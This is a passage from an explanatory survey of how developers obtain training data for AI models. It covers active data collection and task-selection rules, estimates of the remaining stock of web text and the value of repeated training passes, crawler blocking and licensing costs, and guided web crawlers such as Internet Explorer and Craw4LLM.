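The proposed remedy has two loops. The inner loop trains the model on the data collected so far, and may use prioritised training to set which data the model trains on most often. The outer loop examines the trained model, finds or creates data the model should learn from, and adds that data to the pool. The pool stays fixed during each round of training but grows from one round to the next.

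Developers who collect fresh data between models already run a loose version of the outer loop. Jiang and colleagues point to video recommendation and traffic prediction, where companies regularly retrain their models but pay little attention to how much the models would learn from each new item. Jiang and colleagues propose choosing data on that basis for as long as the system is in use.

They illustrate the idea with their virtual assistant. Its initial training is conventional. Developers collect conversations between real people and use human feedback to reward friendly, helpful replies. To teach the assistant to use websites, they record hand-written programs doing common errands, then let it practice in a simulated web.

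Active collection starts once people are using the assistant. The developers save the sessions that went badly, using a rough measure such as whether users engaged with what the assistant offered. They also look for patterns in the failures, such as a website the assistant can't navigate or a type of request that tends to get a poor response. Then they collect data on those weaknesses. They can pay crowdworkers to demonstrate a task, crawl the web for videos of people doing it, or have a person take over whenever the assistant's uncertainty is high and record what that person does.

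The assistant can train directly on the new data, and developers can use it to add the missing pages to the simulator. They can also train a generative model on the data to produce variations, so that a few failures on a ferry company's site might become hundreds of practice sites with different calendars and fares. In the last stage, prioritised training, the assistant practises most on the items it can still learn the most from, before the cycle repeats.

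In this example, the assistant's failures show where data is missing, but crowdworkers demonstrate the errands and programmers may extend the simulator by hand. This mixture of people-directed and model-directed collection may be sensible, since a model that gathers data only from its own behavior can narrow what it learns.

### What makes a task worth collecting

Jiang and colleagues describe the outer loop as a teacher that proposes tasks to a student. They borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn best from tasks just beyond what they can manage alone. They say a good teacher looks for tasks that meet three conditions.

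The first condition is improvability, meaning that the student doesn't yet fully succeed. The second is learnability, meaning that it can efficiently learn to do better. Builders of RL tasks apply a crude version of both when they reject tasks that a model always passes or always fails. The third is consistency, meaning that the right behavior in one task doesn't conflict with the right behavior in another.

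*Software²* (Jiang, 2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, gives an example of inconsistent data. The answer to 2 + 2 is 4 in base ten but 11 in base three. A model can't learn from a random mixture of such sums unless it knows which base each one uses. Stating the base in the task removes the conflict.

A task that meets the conditions has high learning potential, meaning the current model should improve a lot by training on it. Researchers can't observe this before training, so they use substitute measures, each of which can mislead.

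| Substitute | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How unlike earlier data the item is | Random noise always looks new |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the model is of the answer | Some outcomes are pure chance |
| Regret | The gap between the model's score and the best possible score | The best possible score may be unknown |
| Change after training | How far the model's predictions move | It requires some training, and memorizing trivia also moves predictions |

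Chance is a particular problem. If a task asks the model to call a fair coin, about half the attempts pass. GRPO, the training method described earlier, makes its largest updates at that pass rate, even though there is nothing to learn. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the random part and subtracting it, or averaging over many attempts. This is easy enough for a coin but harder for a task such as predicting which customers will cancel a subscription, where nobody knows how much of the outcome is luck.

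The most direct way to test whether data is useful is to train on it and see what improves, as Olmo 3's developers did with candidate datasets for midtraining. A system choosing among millions of small tasks would need a method that takes far less compute, such as a second model that predicts how useful each task will be. Those predictions would have to change during training, because a task becomes less useful as the main model learns.

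Even with a perfect measure of learning potential, the system would also need some way to favor tasks that people care about. A list of random telephone numbers meets all three conditions, because the model hasn't learned the numbers, could memorize them, and would contradict nothing else by doing so.

### The selection rule

The simplest rule would be to pick whichever task has the highest learning potential. Jiang and colleagues imagine a generative model that writes tasks as computer programs, and they expect this simple rule to fail in three ways. Most of the programs wouldn't run. Those that did would mostly be nonsense. And once the system found a few that worked, it might keep producing more of the same. They therefore add two terms, one for diversity and one for what they call grounding:

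score(m) = C(m, π) + α_D · Σ D(m, mᵢ) − Σ α_k · G(m, s_k)

Here m is a candidate task and π is the current model. C(m, π) is the task's learning potential for that model.

The middle term rewards diversity. It adds up the distances, D, between the candidate and each task mᵢ on a list of the best tasks found so far, then multiplies the total by a weight, α_D. The distance could be the number of character changes needed to turn one program into the other, or a measure of how differently a neural network represents the two.

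The last term keeps the search close to real needs. People supply seed tasks, s_k, that resemble what they want the model to do. The rule measures the candidate's distance, G, from each seed, multiplies it by that seed's weight, α_k, and subtracts the total. G can measure distance differently than D does. For instance, G could penalize a simulated world that violates the laws of physics.

This invented example has one task already found, one seed task (perhaps booking a train ticket), α_D = 0.5 and α_k = 1.

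| Candidate | Learning potential | Distance to found task | Distance to seed task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange puzzle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.4 |
| New booking site | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Near-copy of a solved task | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0 |

The puzzle would teach the model the most and is the least like anything it has practiced, but it is so far from what users want that the third term cancels all of its learning potential. The booking site scores slightly lower on the first two terms but loses only 0.2 on the third, so it has the highest total. The near-copy is closest to the seed, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

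The booking site's higher score depends on the weights. Without the last term, the puzzle would score 1.3 to the booking site's 1.0, and it still scores higher at any α_k below about 0.43. The rule doesn't specify what the weight should be.

The balance also shifts as the search goes on, because the middle term is a sum. Suppose the booking site is added to the list of found tasks and the puzzle is 0.8 away from it. The puzzle's diversity bonus and its score both double from 0.4 to 0.8, although the puzzle is no more useful than before. The scores of strange tasks will keep rising relative to those of familiar ones until the list reaches its maximum length. Averaging the distances would avoid this effect, but Jiang and colleagues leave open how the weights should change over time.

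The rule also applies to ordinary text if each item in a dataset is treated as a very short task, in which the model receives some text, makes a prediction and gets a score that falls as its error rises. A candidate m can then be a document or a whole dataset. Prioritised training is the special case in which every candidate must come from an existing pool.

### Designing the search instead of the data

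Jiang and colleagues present their proposal as the next step in the history of software. Programmers once had to write out every instruction. With machine learning, they write an objective, such as captioning photographs correctly, and provide examples, and training finds a program that meets the objective. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, named this approach "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay. But people still choose the examples by hand, much as programmers once wrote the instructions. In what Jiang and colleagues call "Software Squared", people would write only the criterion for good data, and the system would find or make the data.

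Computer vision is a precedent for replacing hand design with learning. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, recounts how researchers first tried to program it by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the whole system, which worked better. Clune expects the same to happen to other parts of machine learning that people still design, including the environments in which agents learn.

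In vision, though, researchers had large sets of labelled images, so they could count each system's mistakes. That gave them a reliable score to improve, which let learning replace hand design. Finding such a score is the hard part of automating data collection. Clune calls what to reward an environment generator for "one of the key questions" in this research. The history is a good reason to try automatic data collection, but it is weak evidence that anyone knows how to do it.

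### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that a learner should set its own problems is older than large language models. In Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011), a program searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem-solving software. It accepts a pair only if the old software can't do the new task and the changed software can do both that task and every task learned before. Then it looks for the next pair, favoring those that are quickest to find and check.

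These tests resemble the three later conditions. A task must be unsolved but solvable. If two tasks required contradictory answers, no software could solve both, so the program would reject the second. Schmidhuber also points out that PowerPlay, unlike classical active learning, can invent all its tasks.

In its basic form, PowerPlay has no equivalent of the grounding term, although users can insert their own tasks. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the self-invented tasks will not help with some outside tasks, and may even slow the search for a solution. The method may also collect many easy tasks and neglect harder ones that would be useful later. Jiang and colleagues add that searching at random through pairs of programs takes too much computation to be practical.

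Other researchers questioned whether a search should aim at a goal at all. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) warned that pursuing an objective can prevent a system from reaching it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may stay in a dead end beside the exit, because the real route first leads away from it.

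Their alternative was novelty search. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes the ordinary method they changed, which makes slightly altered copies of a neural network and keeps the ones that do best at a task. Novelty search instead keeps the ones that behave in new ways. Clune reports that it has solved problems on which searching for the goal got stuck. He compares this to the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than attempts to heat food faster. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros later presented the endless production of new things as a grand challenge for computing.

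Clune applied this thinking to training environments. Agents that play against themselves get steadily harder opponents, but an agent that only practices Go will never learn to drive or write poetry. Clune concluded that a system should generate the environments too. Besiroglu and colleagues later used the narrowness of a Go program to argue instead for environments built by experts.

An early attempt, called POET, trained simulated robots on obstacle courses. The program made slightly altered copies of courses that a robot could already handle and kept those that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. It also tried robots from one course on another, and the transferred robot often got past a point where the course's original robot had stopped improving. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so its courses stayed within a range that its designers had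 chosen.

The work on novelty search suggests that useful skills often come from detours that look irrelevant. If so, a selection rule with a strong grounding term will exclude some of the best training tasks, possibly including the strange puzzle in the example. If the term is weak, the system may keep using its computing on puzzles forever. Clune suggests that aiming at a particular task can work if the learner is already close to it, but not for very ambitious goals. By that reasoning, a developer who wants a model to handle a new accounting program should keep the search close to accounting, while one who wants new kinds of ability should allow more detours. Jiang and colleagues list the right amount of grounding as an open question.

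### Learning from experience

More recently, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably can't take it beyond people in important fields, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the existing record. They also argue that a model that keeps improving will soon have little to learn from any fixed method for producing synthetic data. They think the data has to improve as the model does, and that the way to achieve this is for the model to act and learn from the results. Physics World reports that Silver made the same case in a talk, comparing today's AI to a student cramming for an exam and the proposed kind to a baby exploring its world.

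Supporters of this approach cite as their main evidence AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system.

This is impressive leverage, and it qualifies the complaint about fixed simulators. The rules of a formal proving system don't change, but they cover so much mathematics that an agent can keep finding new problems inside them. The broader a fixed source is, the longer it takes to run out. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case because software can check every proof, whereas no equivalent program can check whether an assistant has planned a good holiday.

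Silver and Sutton propose to get scores for such tasks from what happens in the world, using signals they call grounded rewards. For example, someone could bake a cake from the model's recipe and say how it tasted. If an expert only read the recipe and rated it, the model couldn't learn to bake anything better than the expert can recognize on paper. Silver and Sutton's other examples include exam results for a language tutor and heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would combine the relevant signals into a score, which the user's feedback could correct over time.

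In the selection rule, "grounded" means that tasks stay close to what people want done. Silver and Sutton use the word to mean that the score is based on real consequences. A system might well need both, because an assistant could otherwise get accurate feedback on errands that nobody needs, or practice useful errands with a wrong score.

Real consequences can take a long time to appear. A program can run a coding test in seconds, while a language learner may sit an exam only once or twice a year. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about new drugs, which need real-world trials however well they are designed. They think this delay could slow AI's improvement of itself. It would also limit how much data on real consequences a developer could collect.

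An agent can learn from experience without actively choosing its data. An assistant that orders the same groceries every week acts in the world and gets real feedback, but it soon stops learning. Silver and Sutton want agents to explore and expect researchers to develop better methods for it, but they don't say how an agent should choose what to try next. The selection rule addresses that choice but leaves open where a trustworthy score would come from.

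### What the proposal leaves to people

The selection rule is a set of criteria, and Jiang and colleagues say they "do not offer a specific solution" for meeting them. Their paper is a position paper, and its virtual assistant is a thought experiment. Someone who already has the numbers can use the rule to rank three candidates, but the rule doesn't provide those numbers or a way to search an unlimited range of possible tasks for good candidates. Anyone building a guided crawler or a task generator has to work out those parts separately.

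It would also be hard to tell whether such a system was succeeding. Jiang and colleagues call one model more general than another if it meets a set standard on more tasks and does at least as well as the other on every task where the other meets that standard. The result depends on which tasks are counted. If a system kept inventing larger mazes and giving its agent more memory to solve them, the agent would master many new tasks without becoming useful for anything else. Jiang and colleagues found no accepted measure that would detect this.

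People therefore still choose the seed tasks and the weights, decide what makes two tasks similar, and pick the signs of failure that trigger new collection. In an essay in The Gradient, Jiang also expects designers to write a high-level description of the allowed tasks and revise it when learning stalls. Jiang and colleagues present this kind of control as an advantage because it lets people steer the search toward what matters. But the system would direct its own collection only within limits that people set, and a poor choice of seeds could affect every later task.

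How much labor this saves depends on how many useful tasks each seed yields. If an expert spends $1,000 on a seed task and the system develops it into a thousand good ones, the expert's share of the cost is $1 per task. If only three of the thousand are good, that share rises to more than $300, not counting the computing used to generate and reject the rest. AlphaProof's ratio of a thousand to one is encouraging, but it comes from mathematics, where software can discard every faulty proof. For office work, someone might have to check the thousand tasks by hand.

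## How much published text is left, and who may take it

Developers would have less need for expert-built tasks and model-directed collection if they could keep gathering more published text. How long they can do so depends on how much usable text exists, how many times a model can train on it with benefit, and how much of it they are allowed to copy.

### Counting the web's text

Researchers still cite an estimate from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, measured the web indirectly, and they revised their figures in 2024. In the revision, they put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the sum is

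250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The page count is the least certain input, since it could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. When the researchers simulated the whole range of inputs, the median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable after removing duplicates, partly because models in a 2023 experiment did best when trained on about a tenth of the original crawl. At 20 percent, roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text remain. The researchers thought training on the same text several times could increase the effective amount by a factor of up to five. Epoch AI estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion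 to 1,000 trillion.

Reflection AI's filtering suggests that the estimate of 100 trillion distinct tokens may be too high. The company's final English text was 18 percent of what it had after removing near-copies, which is well inside Epoch's range, but only 9 percent of what it had before removing them. At that rate, 510 trillion tokens would leave about 45 trillion. Other developers may filter less strictly, and the rate may differ for other languages, so this figure is a reason to be cautious about the estimate but shouldn't replace it.

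A larger stock of text sits behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole web, including social media and messaging apps, holds 3,100 trillion tokens. They thought using it all would postpone a shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

### The 2024 forecast at the end of 2026

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the stock would run out by comparing it with the growth of training sets. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The researchers averaged this trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power developers could obtain and on training with 20 tokens per parameter. Their median forecast was that a single model would use the entire effective stock in 2028, with a range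 from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on extra text because it is cheaper to run, and heavy use of that practice would bring the date forward by about a year. The original 2022 version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, as PBS recounted when the revision came out.

Published figures show no sign of this. Training sets growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI's table of training sets lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion. Inkling's 45 trillion includes images, audio and video. Epoch's table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for the smaller model released the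 same day, and the larger figure is too far from the rest to rely on.

The developers with the strongest models may have gone further. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token total can include synthetic text or repeated passes, so it may overstate how much published text a model has used. Even developers who release their models openly rarely explain where their text came from. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases and found that 37 gave the size of the data. Of the 27 that included the weights but not the means to reproduce them, only five met the audit's standard for explaining how the developer acquired the data.

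With those cautions, the time left follows from three numbers: the stock S, the largest known training set D, and the yearly growth factor g.

years left = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

If training sets start at Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and grow 2.4 times a year, they would reach 100 trillion tokens, one full pass over the text, in 1.2 years, or early 2028. The faster growth estimate that accompanies Epoch AI's table, 3.7 times a year, shortens this to 0.8 years. But the largest disclosed sets have grown more slowly than either rate. They tripled from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to Inkling's 45 trillion in July 2026, which is about 1.6 times a year. At that pace, the text would last 2.2 years.

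### Training on the same text again

Developers can extend the supply by training on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes the usual guidance, from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues: up to four passes barely hurt the model, but the gains from further passes fade quickly.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss of value more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text, then looked up how much fresh text a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. The value of a repeated token is

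η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where U is the amount of distinct text, D is the total the model trained on, counting repeats, and U_eq is the equivalent amount of fresh text. Suppose a model makes four passes over 10 billion tokens and ends up as good as one trained once on 34 billion. The 30 billion repeated tokens did the work of 24 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8.

In their tests, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

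These values can go directly into the sum. Text that a model reads R times is worth 1 + η(R − 1) times as much as text it reads once. The table starts from 100 trillion distinct tokens and a training set of 36 trillion.

| Passes | Average value of a repeat | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) | Years left at 3.7× growth | At 2.4× | At 1.6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
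| 2 | 0.9 | 190 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 300 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 550 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

Training on the same text five times triples the effective stock, which matches Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens. But if data use grows 2.4 times a year, tripling the stock delays running out by only 15 months. The growth rate matters more than the number of passes or most of the disagreement about the size of the web.

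The number of useful passes may shrink as models grow. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the penalty for repetition rises faster than the ratio of model size to distinct text. The effect on the largest models is unclear because many of them use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Chai and Xiong's formula gives between five and six passes if all the parameters are counted and about 13 if only those in use are counted, but this extrapolates well beyond the range they tested.

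A developer with more computing power than text can also change how it trains. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Extra passes and parameters helped at first, then made the models worse as they began to memorize the text. The researchers got better results with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling a model's parameters toward zero during training. For their largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They projected that a standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination, even with unlimited compute.

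If that factor held for the whole web, it would add just under two years at growth of 2.4 times a year. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling curves that the gain persists with more data, but their main test used 200 million tokens, which is 1/500,000 of 100 trillion. Training time is another obstacle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the best results from a small pool of text can take a prohibitive number of training steps. Those steps have to run one after another, so adding machines doesn't remove the wait.

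### Blocking crawlers and charging them

All these estimates assume that developers may copy what they find. Site owners can object through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit, though crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the sites behind C4, an older open corpus made from Common Crawl. Within one year, robots.txt rules had closed off at least 5 percent of C4's tokens, and at least 28 percent of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of all C4 tokens.

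Network companies can enforce such wishes. Cloudflare delivers web pages for nearly 20 percent of the internet, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, so it can refuse a crawler before the request reaches the site. In July 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* reported that the company planned to block AI crawlers by default. That month Cloudflare also introduced Pay Per Crawl, a private trial that let site owners charge AI crawlers for access.

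A year later, Cloudflare (2026) divided AI bots into those that index pages for search, those that act for a user, and those that collect training data. From September 15, 2026, new domains would by default admit search bots and block the other two kinds on pages with advertisements. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* adds that free accounts would switch too unless their owners opted out, and that the block would extend to mixed-purpose crawlers that give sites no way to refuse AI use. That extension could have a large effect, since by Cloudflare's count mixed-purpose bots do 36.6 percent of crawling, compared with 51.8 percent for training bots. A publisher that refused a mixed-purpose bot used to risk disappearing from search results.

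Blocking crawlers mostly affects text that developers haven't copied yet. Developers keep their earlier crawls, so a site that starts blocking crawlers in 2026 withholds only its new articles.

### What books and news cost

The clearest price so far for published text comes from a legal settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. AP (2026) reported that it covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them.

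If the average book has 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, the settlement covers about 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of Qwen3's training set. At the same price, a trillion tokens of books would require 8 million titles and cost $24 billion.

But the $3,000 was compensation for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of lawful copies. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal and that Anthropic was at fault for how it acquired them. If other courts agree, a developer could buy 8 million books at $20 each for $160 million, plus the cost of scanning. The question is still open. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft, in a separate case, has asked a Manhattan federal court to rule that training on books and news articles is fair use and therefore needs no license.

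Some developers have paid for text without waiting for the courts to rule. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal put the value of OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, at more than $250 million over five years. Later that year HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year AI license, half of a $5,000 fee, so the negotiated price for a book was close to the settlement's.

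### Running out, or running out of free text

Villalobos and colleagues' figures support the view that the supply of text itself is running out. If training sets again grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a single model could use all the usable public text by about 2030, even if it trained on that text ten times and every site allowed crawlers. Licensing would barely delay this, because the books and news on offer contain little text compared with the web.

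The disclosed figures fit better with a shortage of free and convenient text than with a shortage of text overall. Training sets have grown slowly since early 2025, and at that pace, price and permission could limit developers before they run out of text. But the slow growth is ambiguous evidence. Developers may have stopped adding text because they had already taken most of what passed their filters, or because they preferred to use their computing power for reinforcement learning.

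The shortage also varies by subject. Microsoft had general web text to spare but made five or more passes over its mathematics text, which by Chai and Xiong's measure is around the point where a repeat loses half its value. A developer short of mathematics text can look for pages that earlier crawls missed, license textbooks, or pay someone to write new problems.

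## Does a guided search of the web beat an undirected crawl?

A developer can find useful pages that earlier crawls missed by crawling more of the web and filtering more strictly, or by steering the crawler toward pages that are likely to help. Programs that teach themselves from the web predate large language models. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) described NELL, which gathered over 242,000 "beliefs" from web pages in 67 days, about 74 percent of them correct. *NEIL* (Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2013) described a similar program for images. Neither program aimed its search at a particular task, but later researchers tried to do so, first for images and then for text.

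### An image model that searches for its own training data

Li, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Explorer*, built a system that trains an image model for one task by searching for useful pictures. The user supplies a set of unlabeled pictures, such as photographs of cats and dogs whose breeds the model should learn to tell apart. The model usually starts with some training on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million pictures, and on the user's own set. The system then repeats six steps:

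1. Draw 256 concepts from WordNet, a database containing 146,347 nouns and noun phrases.
2. Get a descriptor for each concept from GPT-J, a small language model, so that "duck" might become "baby duck".
3. Download up to 100 Google Images results for each phrase, or about 25,000 pictures in all.
4. Train the model on these pictures and twice as many older ones, without labels.
5. Score each new picture by its average similarity to the 15 target pictures it most resembles, and keep the better half for later rounds.
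6. Predict the scores of untried concepts, and favor the most promising ones in the next round.

The software measures similarity in step 5 by comparing lists of numbers that the model itself produces, one for each picture. This similarity is a substitute for how much each picture improves the model, which would take too much repeated training to measure. Using 15 neighbors also matters, because when the software compared each download with only its closest target picture, a few odd photographs in a food dataset led it to reward pictures of zebras and books.

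Step 6 makes the search practical by predicting which concepts are worth searching for. If "golden retriever" brought back useful pictures, "labrador retriever" probably will too. The software represents the meaning of each concept as numbers, then uses a statistical method called Gaussian process regression to estimate an untried concept's score from the scores of similar concepts. The method also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, and the software adds one standard deviation to the estimate so that it also tries uncertain concepts. The 250 top-ranked concepts then get 80 percent of the searches, the next 750 get 10 percent, and all the others share the remaining 10 percent.

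Li and colleagues calculate how much searching such predictions could save. Suppose that the relevant concepts form c clusters of s concepts each, in a vocabulary of n. Finding all of them by random search takes n × H(cs) tries on average, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If finding one member of a cluster reveals the others, the average falls to n × H(c)/s. For two clusters of 100 in the WordNet vocabulary, random search takes about 860,000 tries and the guided search about 2,200. Real predictions are less reliable, but the search still found relevant pictures quickly. Only 0.3 percent of the vocabulary referred to cats, dogs or their wild relatives, yet relevant pictures made up most of the downloads by the fourth round.

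For each dataset, the system ran for 30 to 40 hours on one graphics card, made more than 10,000 queries and downloaded over a million pictures. Li and colleagues compared it with random search and CLIP, an OpenAI model of the same general design trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, after the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output.

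| Dataset | Starting model | Random search | Guided search | Guided search with descriptors | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap (birds) | 39.9 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| Food101 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 58.0 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 80.1 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-100 (mixed) | 84.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
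| FMoW (satellite) | 52.5 | 54.3 | – | 54.1 | 44.9 |

The full system beat CLIP on flowers, pets and satellite pictures, but fell short on the other four datasets. When Li and colleagues also gave it the category names, it passed CLIP on birds, scoring 62.8 percent. It beat random search on every dataset except the satellite one. For that dataset, the researchers had hand-written phrases such as "a satellite photo of" for both kinds of search, and those phrases may have mainly determined what both searches found.

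Li and colleagues gave the random searches descriptors only in the satellite test, so their other comparisons don't separate the effect of guidance from that of descriptors. When neither search used descriptors, guided search scored between 0.5 and 3.8 points higher than random search on five datasets and 1.7 points lower on VOC2007. Adding descriptors to the guided search gained another 11 points on birds. The variety that descriptors add probably helps less when the concepts are irrelevant, but some of the full system's lead may still come from more varied queries rather than better-aimed ones.

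Google's search engine, which ranks pictures using captions, clicks, links and other signals, also contributed to the guided system's lead. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a basic search engine of their own, which matched queries to the captions of about 600 million stored pictures. With this engine and no category names, the guided system led random search by less than a point on food and pets and trailed it slightly on flowers.

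Test pictures that leaked into the downloads don't explain the gains. On birds, the search downloaded about 1.5 percent of the test set, without labels, while accuracy rose by 14.5 points. On the four other datasets that the researchers checked, it downloaded at most 0.14 percent of the test set.

Li and colleagues also tried training on the stored pictures most similar to each target picture. On pets, this scored 81.6 percent by a nearest-neighbor measure, compared with 87.0 percent for Internet Explorer. They suspect that the retrieved pictures were too similar to the target set to add much. Jiang and colleagues' selection rule includes a diversity term that guards against the same problem.

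### Steering a text crawler with a quality filter

A general language model has no small target set to search for, so Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, guided their crawler with DCLM's open quality classifier, which Reflection AI later used as its baseline. The crawler starts from 10,000 random addresses, follows the links on those pages, and scores each linked page. It then takes the 10,000 highest-scoring pages in the queue, follows their links, and repeats until it has collected 20 million pages. This can work because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

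Yu and colleagues simulated the crawl on 900 million English pages stored in ClueWeb22, a collection from a commercial search engine. They trained a 411-million-parameter model on the pages from each crawl and tested it on 23 tasks. For an upper limit, they trained an "oracle" model on pages drawn from the top-scoring tenth of the whole collection. The crawler that ranked pages by incoming links represents centrality rankings like Common Crawl's.

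| How the crawler chose pages | Pages collected | Pages used for training | Share of oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 20 million | 69.5% |
| At random | 20 million | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | Best 20 million | 83.3% |
| At random | 40 million | Best 20 million | 87.7% |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 20 million | 95.3% |

Craw4LLM came within 5 percent of the oracle with 20 million pages, or 2.2 percent of the collection. But it had to visit about 46 million pages to collect them, because it can score a page's text only after fetching it. Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-count crawler would need 96 million pages to do as well. Craw4LLM collected 21 percent as many pages as that and visited 48 percent as many.

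The fairer comparison is therefore with the random crawl that fetched 40 million pages and kept the best half. Craw4LLM's lead over that crawl is under 8 percentage points, compared with 17 over the smaller random crawl. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. Craw4LLM was well ahead on world knowledge but behind on reading comprehension, where it scored 0.083 to the larger random crawl's 0.126, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

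A crawler can avoid fetching every candidate page by guessing each page's quality from the pages that link to it. In *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling*, Pezzuti, MacAvaney and Tonellotto (2025) tested two versions of this method. One gives a new address the score of the first page found linking to it, and the other lowers that score if the crawler later finds a worse page linking there. They compared both with breadth-first crawling, which follows links in the order it finds them, in a simulated crawl of 29 million pages. The share of fetched pages that answered a test query rose by up to 149 percent for full questions but only up to 20 percent for keyword searches. These results support the guessing method, but they don't show how much it would help pretraining, because the study was designed for search engines and trained no language model.

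### Sampling each site before crawling it

A crawler could also make its decisions one website at a time. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, examined whether pages on the same host tend to be similar in quality. He scored 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host.

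That share determines how much a few pages reveal about a site. Call it ρ, and let m be the number of pages sampled. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the sample's average score, where 0 means the average is pure noise and 1 means that it ranks hosts perfectly:

reliability = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

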